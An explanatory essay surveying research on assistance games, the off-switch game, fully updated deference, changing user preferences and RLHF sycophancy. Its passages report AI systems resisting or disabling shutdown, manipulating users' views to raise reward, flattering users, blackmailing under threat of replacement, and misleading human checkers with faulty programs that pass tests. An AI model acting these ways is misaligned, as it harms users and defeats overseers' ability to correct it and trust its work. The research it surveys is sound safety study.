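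Each feature in the user model gives the assistant another possible reason for an order. The $139 flight includes a bag and lands in time for lunch with the woman's friend. If the model contains only price and comfort, this flight looks worse than the $124 nonstop on both, so no weights on those two features could make it the best choice. Milli and colleagues proved that an assistant that acts on its estimate of the weights never follows an order that no possible weights would make best. This assistant would therefore refuse to book the $139 flight however many times she asked.

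An irrelevant feature does less harm. If the model includes the plane's colour, the assistant may briefly infer that she likes blue planes, but it will still book the flight she asked for, and later orders will correct the mistake. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving assistants too many features rather than too few. Their evidence comes from simulated users with randomly generated tastes, so the size of the effect for real people is unknown, but the same reasoning should apply to them.

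Errors about the user's reliability are less of a problem for the assistant in these simulations. A wrong value of β scales all its estimated weights by the same factor, so the best option stays the same. The same error can change what the supposedly optimal assistant chooses, because that assistant also has prior beliefs and uses β to decide how far an order should shift them. The flight example likewise comes out differently for users who are right 80% and 95% of the time.

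*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied methods that infer what someone values from noisily rational behaviour. If the inferred values must rank every course of action correctly, these methods can tolerate a wrong β but no other mistake about how the person behaves. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concluded that many plausible errors can make the inferences badly wrong, and that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of errors. These results concern what a method can guarantee, so a particular assistant may do better in practice.

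Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the assistant to detect missing features. The assistant obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it fits weights to that order alone and checks whether those weights would lead it to the same choice. With a good set of features, the weights nearly always should. If they often don't, the assistant concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

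The test can miss errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an assistant that can't tell two actions apart. Such an assistant might file refundable and non-refundable tickets under the single label "economy". If the woman buys ten refundable tickets, the assistant correctly predicts "economy" each time and passes the test. It might then start buying tickets itself and choose only non-refundable ones.

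Even a complete list of the user's possible goals may not be enough if the assistant starts out too confident. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person might want either of two shapes. The first needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first and puts a block at the side.

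The robot assumes that she acts as if she were working alone. Someone who wanted the first shape would always start at the side, while someone who wanted the second would do so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape was b, it rises to

2b / (1 + b).

When b is less than one third, the result is less than one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top wouldn't help her either, because the robot would then add a block at the side and build the same wrong shape, so even a perfectly rational person has no move that can correct it.

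Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. If she had wanted the second shape, she could have made that clear by putting her block on top, so a block at the side now means the first shape. Similarly, if the woman booking a flight knows that her assistant favours comfort, she might type "cheapest" only when she means it. The benefit depends partly on users understanding their assistants. If she typed the word carelessly, an assistant that takes it as a signal will be more likely to act on her mistake. But she can correct it by saying something else, because it responds to what she says.

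### The off-switch game

A related question is whether an assistant should let the user stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering one action, which is worth U to the user, where U may be negative. Only the user knows U.

The robot can act at once, which gives her U. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, so that she can either approve it or switch the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that she approves, the robot's incentive to wait is

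W = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. A rational user approves the action exactly when it is good for her, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. W is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad.

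Suppose an assistant finds a discounted hotel room and estimates a 70% chance that booking it would benefit the user by $60 and a 30% chance that it would cost her $100. Booking at once is worth $12 on average (0.7 × $60 − 0.3 × $100). Waiting for her decision is worth $42 on average (0.7 × $60) if she is rational, because she would reject the booking if it would cost her money.

Users sometimes decide wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. A robot that is certain what the user wants should defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot can defer to a user who makes some mistakes, as long as her decisions depend enough on whether the action is good for her.

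Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the user choose correctly with any given probability. Let p be the probability that the action is good, G the average gain if it is, L the average loss if it isn't, and q the probability that she chooses correctly. Waiting is better than acting at once when

(1 − p) × q × L > p × (1 − q) × G.

The left side is the expected loss she prevents by blocking bad actions, and the right side is the expected gain she gives up by blocking good ones. If she is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth $27.60 in the hotel example, still much more than the $12 from acting at once. But if the assistant were 95% sure that the booking was good, acting at once would be worth $52, compared with $44.60 for waiting. When gains and losses are equal, the assistant should act without her approval only if p is greater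 than q, the same threshold as in the flight example.

An assistant that was extremely unsure of itself would stay deferential but be of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, users got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait and less helpful, especially when it had many options.

The original game also assumes that the robot has no relevant information that the user lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each. Not running it is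 worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code can do little harm and her approval tells the assistant whether to run new code. The best policy is therefore for the assistant to sometimes act without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational.

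Garber and colleagues also proved that an assistant that knows everything the user knows never needs to defer to her. In their model, then, a good enough user model could justify ignoring her altogether. In practice, she will often know something the assistant doesn't, such as her plan to have lunch with a friend. Under the theory, the assistant can also always let her decide without losing any value if it can tell her everything relevant it has found. For the flight, it might only need to list the bag fees. Telling her only part of what it has found is less dependable, and in some cases giving her more information makes the best assistant defer less.

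### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

An assistant that defers because it is uncertain may stop once it has learned enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a version of this problem. If a robot can learn about the user's wishes in some other way, it may have a reason to disable its off switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has made this into a general objection called the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that wrongly believes people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only which colour they prefer. When they try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour. Once they answer "red", it has no further reason to listen to them.

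Any system that learns what people want needs a rule for turning evidence into conclusions about their wishes. If the rule is wrong, the system may reach the wrong conclusion even after seeing all the evidence. Until it has seen all the evidence, it has some reason to let people stop it, since they know things it doesn't. But by its own estimate, it would do better to avoid being stopped, learn what they know, and then act. It can foresee this from the start, so it may resist being switched off even while it is still uncertain about what people want.

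A booking assistant could have a milder form of the problem. If legroom is the only open question in its user model, the assistant will ask the woman how much legroom she wants and then treat her complaints about the price as noise.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied that the paperclip example assumes the mistake it is meant to demonstrate. The AI could become certain of a false goal only if its designers had assigned the true one zero probability at the start. A well-designed system would keep every serious possibility open and act cautiously while it learned. Russell also argued that continuing to observe people after they have tried to stop the system is itself an action, so the system should ask permission for that too unless it is certain to be harmless. He added that if the system's final estimate of the goal were only very slightly wrong,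 people would probably still be much better off than without its help.

Yudkowsky answered that a system could stop asking while still uncertain, once it expects that further evidence won't be worth the effort of getting it. It will then act on the average of the remaining possibilities, which could be far from what people want. He also argued that even a perfect learning rule would only produce a system that nobody needs to stop, without ensuring that people could stop it.

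Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell's argument works unless the system's model of human wishes could end up wrong in a way that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's works. For assistants that model individual users, the evidence favours Yudkowsky on this narrower point, because their user models leave things out and watching someone for longer doesn't show which of her choices were mistakes. Even so, a booking assistant is more likely to stop asking the user questions too early than to resist being switched off.

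Carey shows how a simple programming error can produce the same failure. A system can take a safe action worth 1 to the user or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what she wants. One system in ten has a sign error and values the −50 outcome at +54. It takes the risky action whatever she says, even if she tells it to shut down, because it calculates that continuing is worth at least 2. The −50 outcome therefore happens in 5% of cases, which subtracts 2.5 from her average result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy would give her a positive expected result.

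The theorem that acting on the posterior mean never does worse assumes that the system's model is right, so it doesn't protect the user here. The faulty system is uncertain about what she wants, as it should be under the theory, but its programmers gave it no uncertainty about the part of its model that is wrong.

### Limits that don't depend on the user model

Carey's remedy is to make the faulty system shut down whenever the user tells it to, whatever it has calculated. The user can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working system takes the safe action, which earns her 1. A faulty system ignores that order but shuts down when told to, which earns her 0. Her average result is 0.9.

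This fails if the system can avoid the shutdown command. Rewarding it for shutting down creates another problem, because systems that work properly may then shut down too. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. He leaves open how to create the right incentives.

Developers can also limit overrides in advance. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes three ways for a machine to decide when to consider refusing an instruction. It can follow a fixed list of users, tasks or situations, apply a reasoning procedure with a set threshold, or learn from experience which instructions to question. A fixed list is the simplest but works poorly in cases its designers didn't expect. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that an agent's freedom to disobey should match the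 level of autonomy people have given it.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a mandate to act is more than an inferred preference. The assistant may be right that the woman would enjoy the $260 seat, but that doesn't give it permission to buy one with her money. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that responding to human control and benefiting the user are logically independent, so an assistant that stops whenever she tells it to can still book bad flights.

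A rule against spending more than the user asked for without her approval would sometimes leave her worse off. In the flight example, she would miss a gain of 10% of the stakes if the assistant's 90% starting figure is right, but avoid a loss of 30% if the right figure is 50%. If those are the only two possibilities, overriding her request is better on average only when the 90% figure has more than a 75% chance of being right. Milli and colleagues also recommend that assistants err on the side of obedience for now. Under the rule, the assistant could still show her the $260 seat and ask.

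## Which preferences count when the user's wishes change?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Alice, who has health problems, to introduce a problem that obedience can't solve. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it follows one of her instructions and breaks another.

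Unlike the man who ordered fast food every night, whose values may have stayed the same but were hard to work out, Alice may really have changed her mind, and the assistant may have influenced her. Carroll and colleagues continue her story with an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than urging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made her first request.

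### A model in which the user can change

The usual mathematical model of an AI agent is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent observes the state of the world, s, and takes an action, a, which leads to a new state, s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′), which stays the same throughout, scores each step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic reward* model adds the user's cognitive state, θ. This covers anything in her that affects how she judges the assistant's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. Both the world and the user can change at every step, with probabilities

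T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Because these probabilities depend on a, the assistant's action can change the standard the user judges it by. The same action can also have several scores, one for each state of mind the user could be in. Sometimes one policy scores best in all of them. When none does, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which scores count.

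They don't try to separate preferences from the rest of θ, because the methods developers use to learn reward functions from people don't either. Such a system may not distinguish a hungry Alice from one who has reconsidered her diet.

### Why maximising satisfaction can favour changing the user

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original views. The table gives the value of each action to each version of Bob.

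| | Show him the content | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob as he is** | −100 | +10 |
| **Bob once influenced** | +100 | −100 |

Each version of Bob also has preferences about the other's life. The current Bob doesn't want conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the influenced Bob wants them even if he stops believing them.

Suppose the system runs for ten steps and maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. Leaving him alone scores 10 per step, or 100 in total. Showing him the content every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. The system therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start. Over two steps it would have left him alone, since that scores 20 and showing him the content scores 0, but over three or more steps showing him the content scores higher.

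Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version for settings with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the user's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to spot such cases in a diagram of causes and effects. An agent making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from the decision, through that thing, to the agent's payoff. Here the path runs from the content, through Bob's views, to the scores.

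Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but a system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because users click immediately and lose trust only later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

One could accept the result on the grounds that the system did Bob a favour by leaving him 700 points better off, but this assumes that satisfaction adds up over time and that 100 points mean the same to Bob before and after the influence. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Another reply is that Bob's objection must be stronger than −100 if he really minds losing ten steps of his life to conspiracy theories. He would have to score the first showing below −800 to prevent the change. But the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and each could keep answering the other with more extreme scores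 forever.

### Why the user's first preferences aren't a safe standard

One remedy is to score everything by the preferences the user had at the start. His later views then don't affect the payoff, so the system has no direct incentive to change them. If Bob starts with his original views, the system doesn't try to change them.

If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, however, the system keeps him one. If he loses interest, it shows him the material again, over his objections, because that fits his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he may repeat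 the views that the chatbot has kept in place.

Serving a user's initial preferences can also lead them into a life they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition gets him writing and keeps him at it. Derek finds that he dislikes being a poet and scores every further step at −10, but the assistant counts only his initial preferences.

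### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. Each one either treats the preferences of a different version of the user as decisive or limits what the assistant may do to the user.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
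| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so manipulating Bob pays even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Locks in a bad starting point, or makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as he would have developed without the assistant | Can't improve on that development, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't alter how his views develop | Rules out welcome changes too, and often leaves only inaction |
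| Myopic reward | The user now, one step at a time | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user that someone has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the result can still lead away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become, each of whom must find the assistant at least as good as nothing | Often permits only inaction, as with Bob |

Many recommender systems roughly resemble the first of these, because they maximise clicks, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training on human comparisons of answers is closer to final reward, since people compare the answers after reading them.

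Carroll and colleagues' examples are toy problems with numbers they chose, so they prove that each objective can go wrong but not how often it would with real users. Still, the assistant in these examples already knows every version of the user perfectly, including how each of its actions would change him, so a better user model wouldn't remove the difficulty.

They also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge and values it at −100, but once she has exercised, she values it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these numbers can recommend both.

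One could object that the numbers leave out what matters. For instance, Diana may have signed up for a personal trainer, while nobody asked Bob. Carroll and colleagues answer that a designer can't collect every relevant fact about every situation. That is probably true, but a designer could collect some of them, and choosing which ones depends on a view about who should have the final say.

### Who should have the last word?

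The case for following Alice's present preference is the simplest. It's her dinner, and she may know something the assistant doesn't, for example that her doctor has relaxed the diet. Parfit described a related view, the present-aim theory, that people should act on their present aims and needn't give special weight to their future ones.

If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, though, Alice can't get the help she first asked for. People often expect to weaken and ask someone else to hold them to a plan. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such arrangements under the name "egonomics". Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI assistant can commit itself to a plan more firmly than a person can, as long as the user can't switch it off. Alice presumably can switch hers off, or pick up her phone and order the burger herself. A refusal would delay her by a few minutes, which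 may be enough to help on a bad evening without imposing much on a good one.

The assistant could avoid some of this trouble by asking Alice, when she sets the rule, how she would want to lift it. She might choose to require a day's notice. She could then drop the rule within a day if she changed her mind, but if she were only hungry, she would have to wait or place the order herself.

The usual argument for following Alice's first instruction is that her reflective preferences should take priority. The instruction expresses what *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have. Many accounts of what is best for someone appeal to her reflective preferences. We can imagine a better-informed Alice as an ideal adviser who tells the actual Alice what to have for dinner.

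Franklin and colleagues object that the usual conditions for good reflection, such as full information and no pressure, are meta-preferences too. Some people feel that their true wishes show when they are excited or upset, and they may not accept that a calm, well-informed version of themselves speaks for them. The ideal adviser therefore can't be the same for everyone. A weak meta-preference also shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Alice loves burgers and only faintly wishes she didn't, she may still favour eating them after reflection.

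The answer may also depend on when the user reflects. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that people have no stable standard for making decisions that change who they are, because those decisions also change the standards they judge by. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Diana's trainer passes this test, but so does the system that changed Bob, because Bob is delighted after being influenced.

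Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, suggested a stricter test, which requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Bob's system fails this test. The trainer may pass, because the test concerns Diana's overall judgement, which gives some weight to how she feels at other times. She may agree on the whole that the trainer should pester her, even if she doesn't want to get up when it does.

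Pettigrew has also proposed that people facing such decisions take a weighted average of what their different selves want. Applied to Bob's numbers, with weight w on his original views and 1 − w on the influenced ones, this method gives one step of conspiracy content a value of 100 − 200w and one step of inaction a value of 110w − 100. Leaving him alone is better only if w is above about 0.65, so equal weights would favor making him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward, but they point out that it's unclear how to choose the weights and that revising them along the way can lead to inconsistent plans. The theory is also about how people should decide for themselves, and it is more presumptuous for an assistant to set the weights for Bob.

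Alice's interests may be more stable than her wishes, because the health of her arteries doesn't depend on her mood. Appealing to interests helps most when a person's wishes are a poor guide to her good. For example, people can stop wanting things merely because they can't have them, as the philosopher Jon Elster discussed in *Sour Grapes*. Doctors also encounter unreliable wishes in patients with addiction and some illnesses, and bioethicists distinguish choices a person makes freely from those that come from coercion or disease. That distinction supports limited paternalism toward people who can't currently decide for themselves, but not refusing a burger to a competent adult who knows the risks.

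Richard Thaler and Sunstein's milder *libertarian paternalism* allows steering people towards their own goals without coercion or financial pressure. Alice's assistant could list salads first and still order the burger if she asks. Sunstein calls influence manipulative when it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Franklin and colleagues argue more broadly that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Alice might be happy to lose her fear of fast food after talking to a dietitian, but unhappy to lose it because her assistant kept reassuring her.

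On another view, Alice has yet to work out her values, so nobody can look them up. The philosopher John Dewey argued that people form and revise their goals while acting on them. An assistant could then help by asking why she wants to be healthy. If she wants energy for her children, a burger with them on Saturday may fit her goals. The danger is that whoever chooses the questions influences the answers. People favour the same medical treatment more, for example, when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Someone who just wants dinner may also not want to discuss their values.

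For everyday requests, the user's current preferences seem the best default, because she bears the consequences and can correct mistakes. An earlier commitment should count against a sudden change of heart if she understood it and can still get out of it. Her later approval is useful evidence that the assistant served her well, unless the assistant caused that approval, in which case the evidence is weak.

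### What developers write down

Developers have published their own answers, and many train their models on these documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's models to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and to give weight to her long-term flourishing as well as what she wants now. If she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, it says the models should generally favour her autonomy. It treats her reliance on the assistant as acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it.

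OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a rule that lets the model discuss any idea as long as it doesn't cause significant harm to the user or others. The rule is slightly paternalistic because it counts harm to the user. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should also point out when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then respect the user's decision.

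Under either set of principles, Alice's assistant would probably remind her of the diet and, if she insisted, order the food. This is a reasonable way to treat most people, but it lets Alice's current wishes override her earlier ones, which she had asked the assistant not to allow.

Publishing such principles at least lets people see what to expect. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does in order to question it. But publishing principles does not ensure that a model follows them. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) adapted Claude's constitution and other material into a specification and had an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, generate its own training exercises from it. In tests where the model acted as an email agent facing replacement, its rate of unethical actions, such as blackmail, fell from 79.1%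 to 3.8%. On a test of sycophancy, the share of questions where its final answer was correct after a user challenged it rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%. Written principles can change behaviour, but neither test involved a user whose wishes had changed.

### Structured accounts of values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the problem is how developers represent what people care about. A preference ranking can record that Alice prefers burgers to salads, but not whether the reason is taste, habit, stress or an advertisement. Written instructions such as "help the user be healthy" allow for reasons, but the model has to guess what the instructions mean in each new situation.

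Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which set rules for what can count as a value without prescribing which values to hold. Under a thick model, a value might have to be part of living well, as friendship is, and not just a means to something else, as money usually is. The model might also include a test of whether a new value corrects an error or fills a gap in an old one, which would help to distinguish growth from drift. In their example, a user asks for help with healthy living. The assistant learns that she cares about vitality and enjoying exercise, and doesn't just optimise her blood tests.

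Moral Graph Elicitation is an existing method of this kind. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some who began with a biblical prohibition ended up caring that the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the method combines these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

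That is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but the group was deciding how a chatbot should answer. The result doesn't show that an assistant with a structured account of one woman's values would serve her better over several years. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe work on thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

The approach would help in Alice's case if it revealed why she wanted to be healthy. It would help less in Derek's, because his ambition to write poetry is a clear example of a value and still makes him miserable. Bob's case is harder still, because the influenced Bob will say that he has become wiser and that his old views rested on the mistake of believing the newspapers. To reject his claim, the assistant needs to know whether the conspiracy theories are true, which it can't learn from the structure of his values.

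### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that assistants will inevitably influence what people want, so they propose limits on that influence. Their model extends Carroll and colleagues' by tracking the user's beliefs separately from her preferences. It also separates the assistant's actions from the parts of the interaction that designers and institutions control, such as how options are framed. The system tries to improve the user's well-being within five constraints. It should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, leave her with a life she endorses at the end, limit how far it shifts her preferences, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when her preferences are unclear.

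The constraint on beliefs distinguishes cases that the reward numbers alone couldn't. It rules out making Bob a conspiracy theorist, assuming the theories are false, but lets Diana's trainer nudge her, since exercising doesn't give her false beliefs. It would also stop Alice's assistant from telling her that fast food is harmless, but the assistant could still tell her that life is short, which is true.

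For the limit on preferences, Kanwal and Tran compare the user's expected preferences under the assistant with those under some baseline, such as having no assistant. If Δₜ is the distance between the two at time t, the assistant must satisfy

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ at every t.

B is the total influence budget, and δ caps the distance from the baseline at any one time. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much Alice cares about her health. Moving her 5 points for 30 days uses 150 points of budget, the same as moving her 50 points for three days, but a δ of 10 would rule out the 50-point move.

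This is a useful start because it gives auditors something they could in principle measure, but the formula has some odd consequences. A small, permanent improvement counts against the limit every day, so the rule penalizes lasting change most, including the kind people hire personal trainers to achieve. Making Alice care more about her health counts the same as making her care less. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits only the distance from the baseline, and an assistant could reach the limit in one day. And because the formula compares averages, an assistant that was equally likely to turn Alice into a health fanatic or a fast-food devotee might register as having no influence. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix that last problem.

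### Who sets the baseline?

Each of these measurements depends on the baseline. Suppose Alice starts at 70 on the health scale. Without an assistant, and with plenty of advertising from delivery apps, she would have drifted down to 40. With a human dietitian, she would have reached 80. With the assistant, she ends up at 50. The assistant has therefore moved her 10 points towards health compared with having no assistant, but 30 points away from it compared with having the dietitian.

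Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest minimal intervention for some uses and a human tutor for education, and they accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly where a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. Social media researchers have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues list baselines that these researchers have used, including a chronological feed, another recommender system, random recommendations and no platform at all.

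Even an agreed baseline can be hard to measure, because nobody observes the life Alice would have led without her assistant. Experimenters can estimate the baseline for groups by taking a product away from randomly chosen users, as one study did with Facebook before the 2018 American elections. This gets harder as assistants become common, because a person who gives up her assistant still lives among people who take advice from theirs.

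A developer that sets its own baseline has an interest in choosing one that makes its product look harmless. Regulators could set the baseline instead, but they would have to decide how much millions of people ought to care about their diets, and few people would want a government agency to decide that. Lawmakers have found it easier to restrict methods of influence. Franklin and colleagues cite the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways, whatever the direction of the change.

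The remaining option is to let the user choose a baseline from a published list for each part of her life. She would at least know which standard the assistant was using, and an auditor could check the result. But her choice also depends on when someone asks her. A dietitian would seem a sensible standard to Alice on the day she asks for help with her health, but much less so on the day she wants the burger.

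## Why can an assistant please its users without serving them?

People usually judge an answer before they see its results. Developers train assistants partly on these early judgements because they are cheap to collect and arrive within seconds. This training makes assistants better at producing answers that people like. Those answers usually help too, so the exceptions are hard to notice.

### From comparisons to a reward

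From people's choices between pairs of answers, a preference model learns to give every answer a score, r. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. The developer adjusts the preference model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The assistant then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and a training program changes the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

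Suppose the woman tells her assistant that she has found a bargain at $89. In answer A, the assistant congratulates her and offers to book the ticket. In answer B, it tells her that the ticket will cost $149 with a bag and mentions the $139 fare that includes one. The developer shows both answers to 100 raters, who aren't going to Chicago and won't pay for the bag. If 62 prefer A because it is friendlier, r(A) − r(B) = ln(62/38), or about 0.49. Answer A gets the higher reward, although B would have saved the woman $10 and got her to lunch with her friend.

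Training can turn this modest majority into a firm habit. Developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for moving too far from the assistant's earlier behaviour. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy satisfies

odds of A after training = odds of A before × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / τ).

If the assistant was equally likely to give either answer before and τ is 0.1, the odds of the flattering answer rise to about 134 to 1. The assistant now gives that answer more than 99% of the time, including to the 38 people in 100 who would rather have heard about the bag.

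*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence of this amplification in real training is observational, so it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the method of optimising it, or both.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often backed down from correct answers when the user doubted them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

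All five assistants had been trained partly on human feedback, so the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from one of Anthropic's datasets. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored more truthful answers.

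The preference model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested it on answers to people who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. It rated a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, it usually rated the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the false answer higher 45% of the time. The false answers were unusually good because the researchers had picked each as the best of 4,096 attempts. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so the preference model can't have been the only cause.

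Counting agreement can also exaggerate the problem, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore graded whether agreement was appropriate. In three sets of human comparisons, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The margins were often largest where the user had a point.

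How much judges favored agreement with mistaken users depended on who was judging. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own messages. It trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset that sampled annotators across five countries to capture diverse values. The two projects differ in many ways, so this is only a hint, but we would expect this result if people enjoy being agreed with more than seeing others agreed with. A company that trains on its own users' votes would then run a greater risk of rewarding agreement with mistakes than one that hires outsiders.

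People may also approve an answer because they can't find its mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human checkers had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Once the models were trained, the checkers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although it was hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

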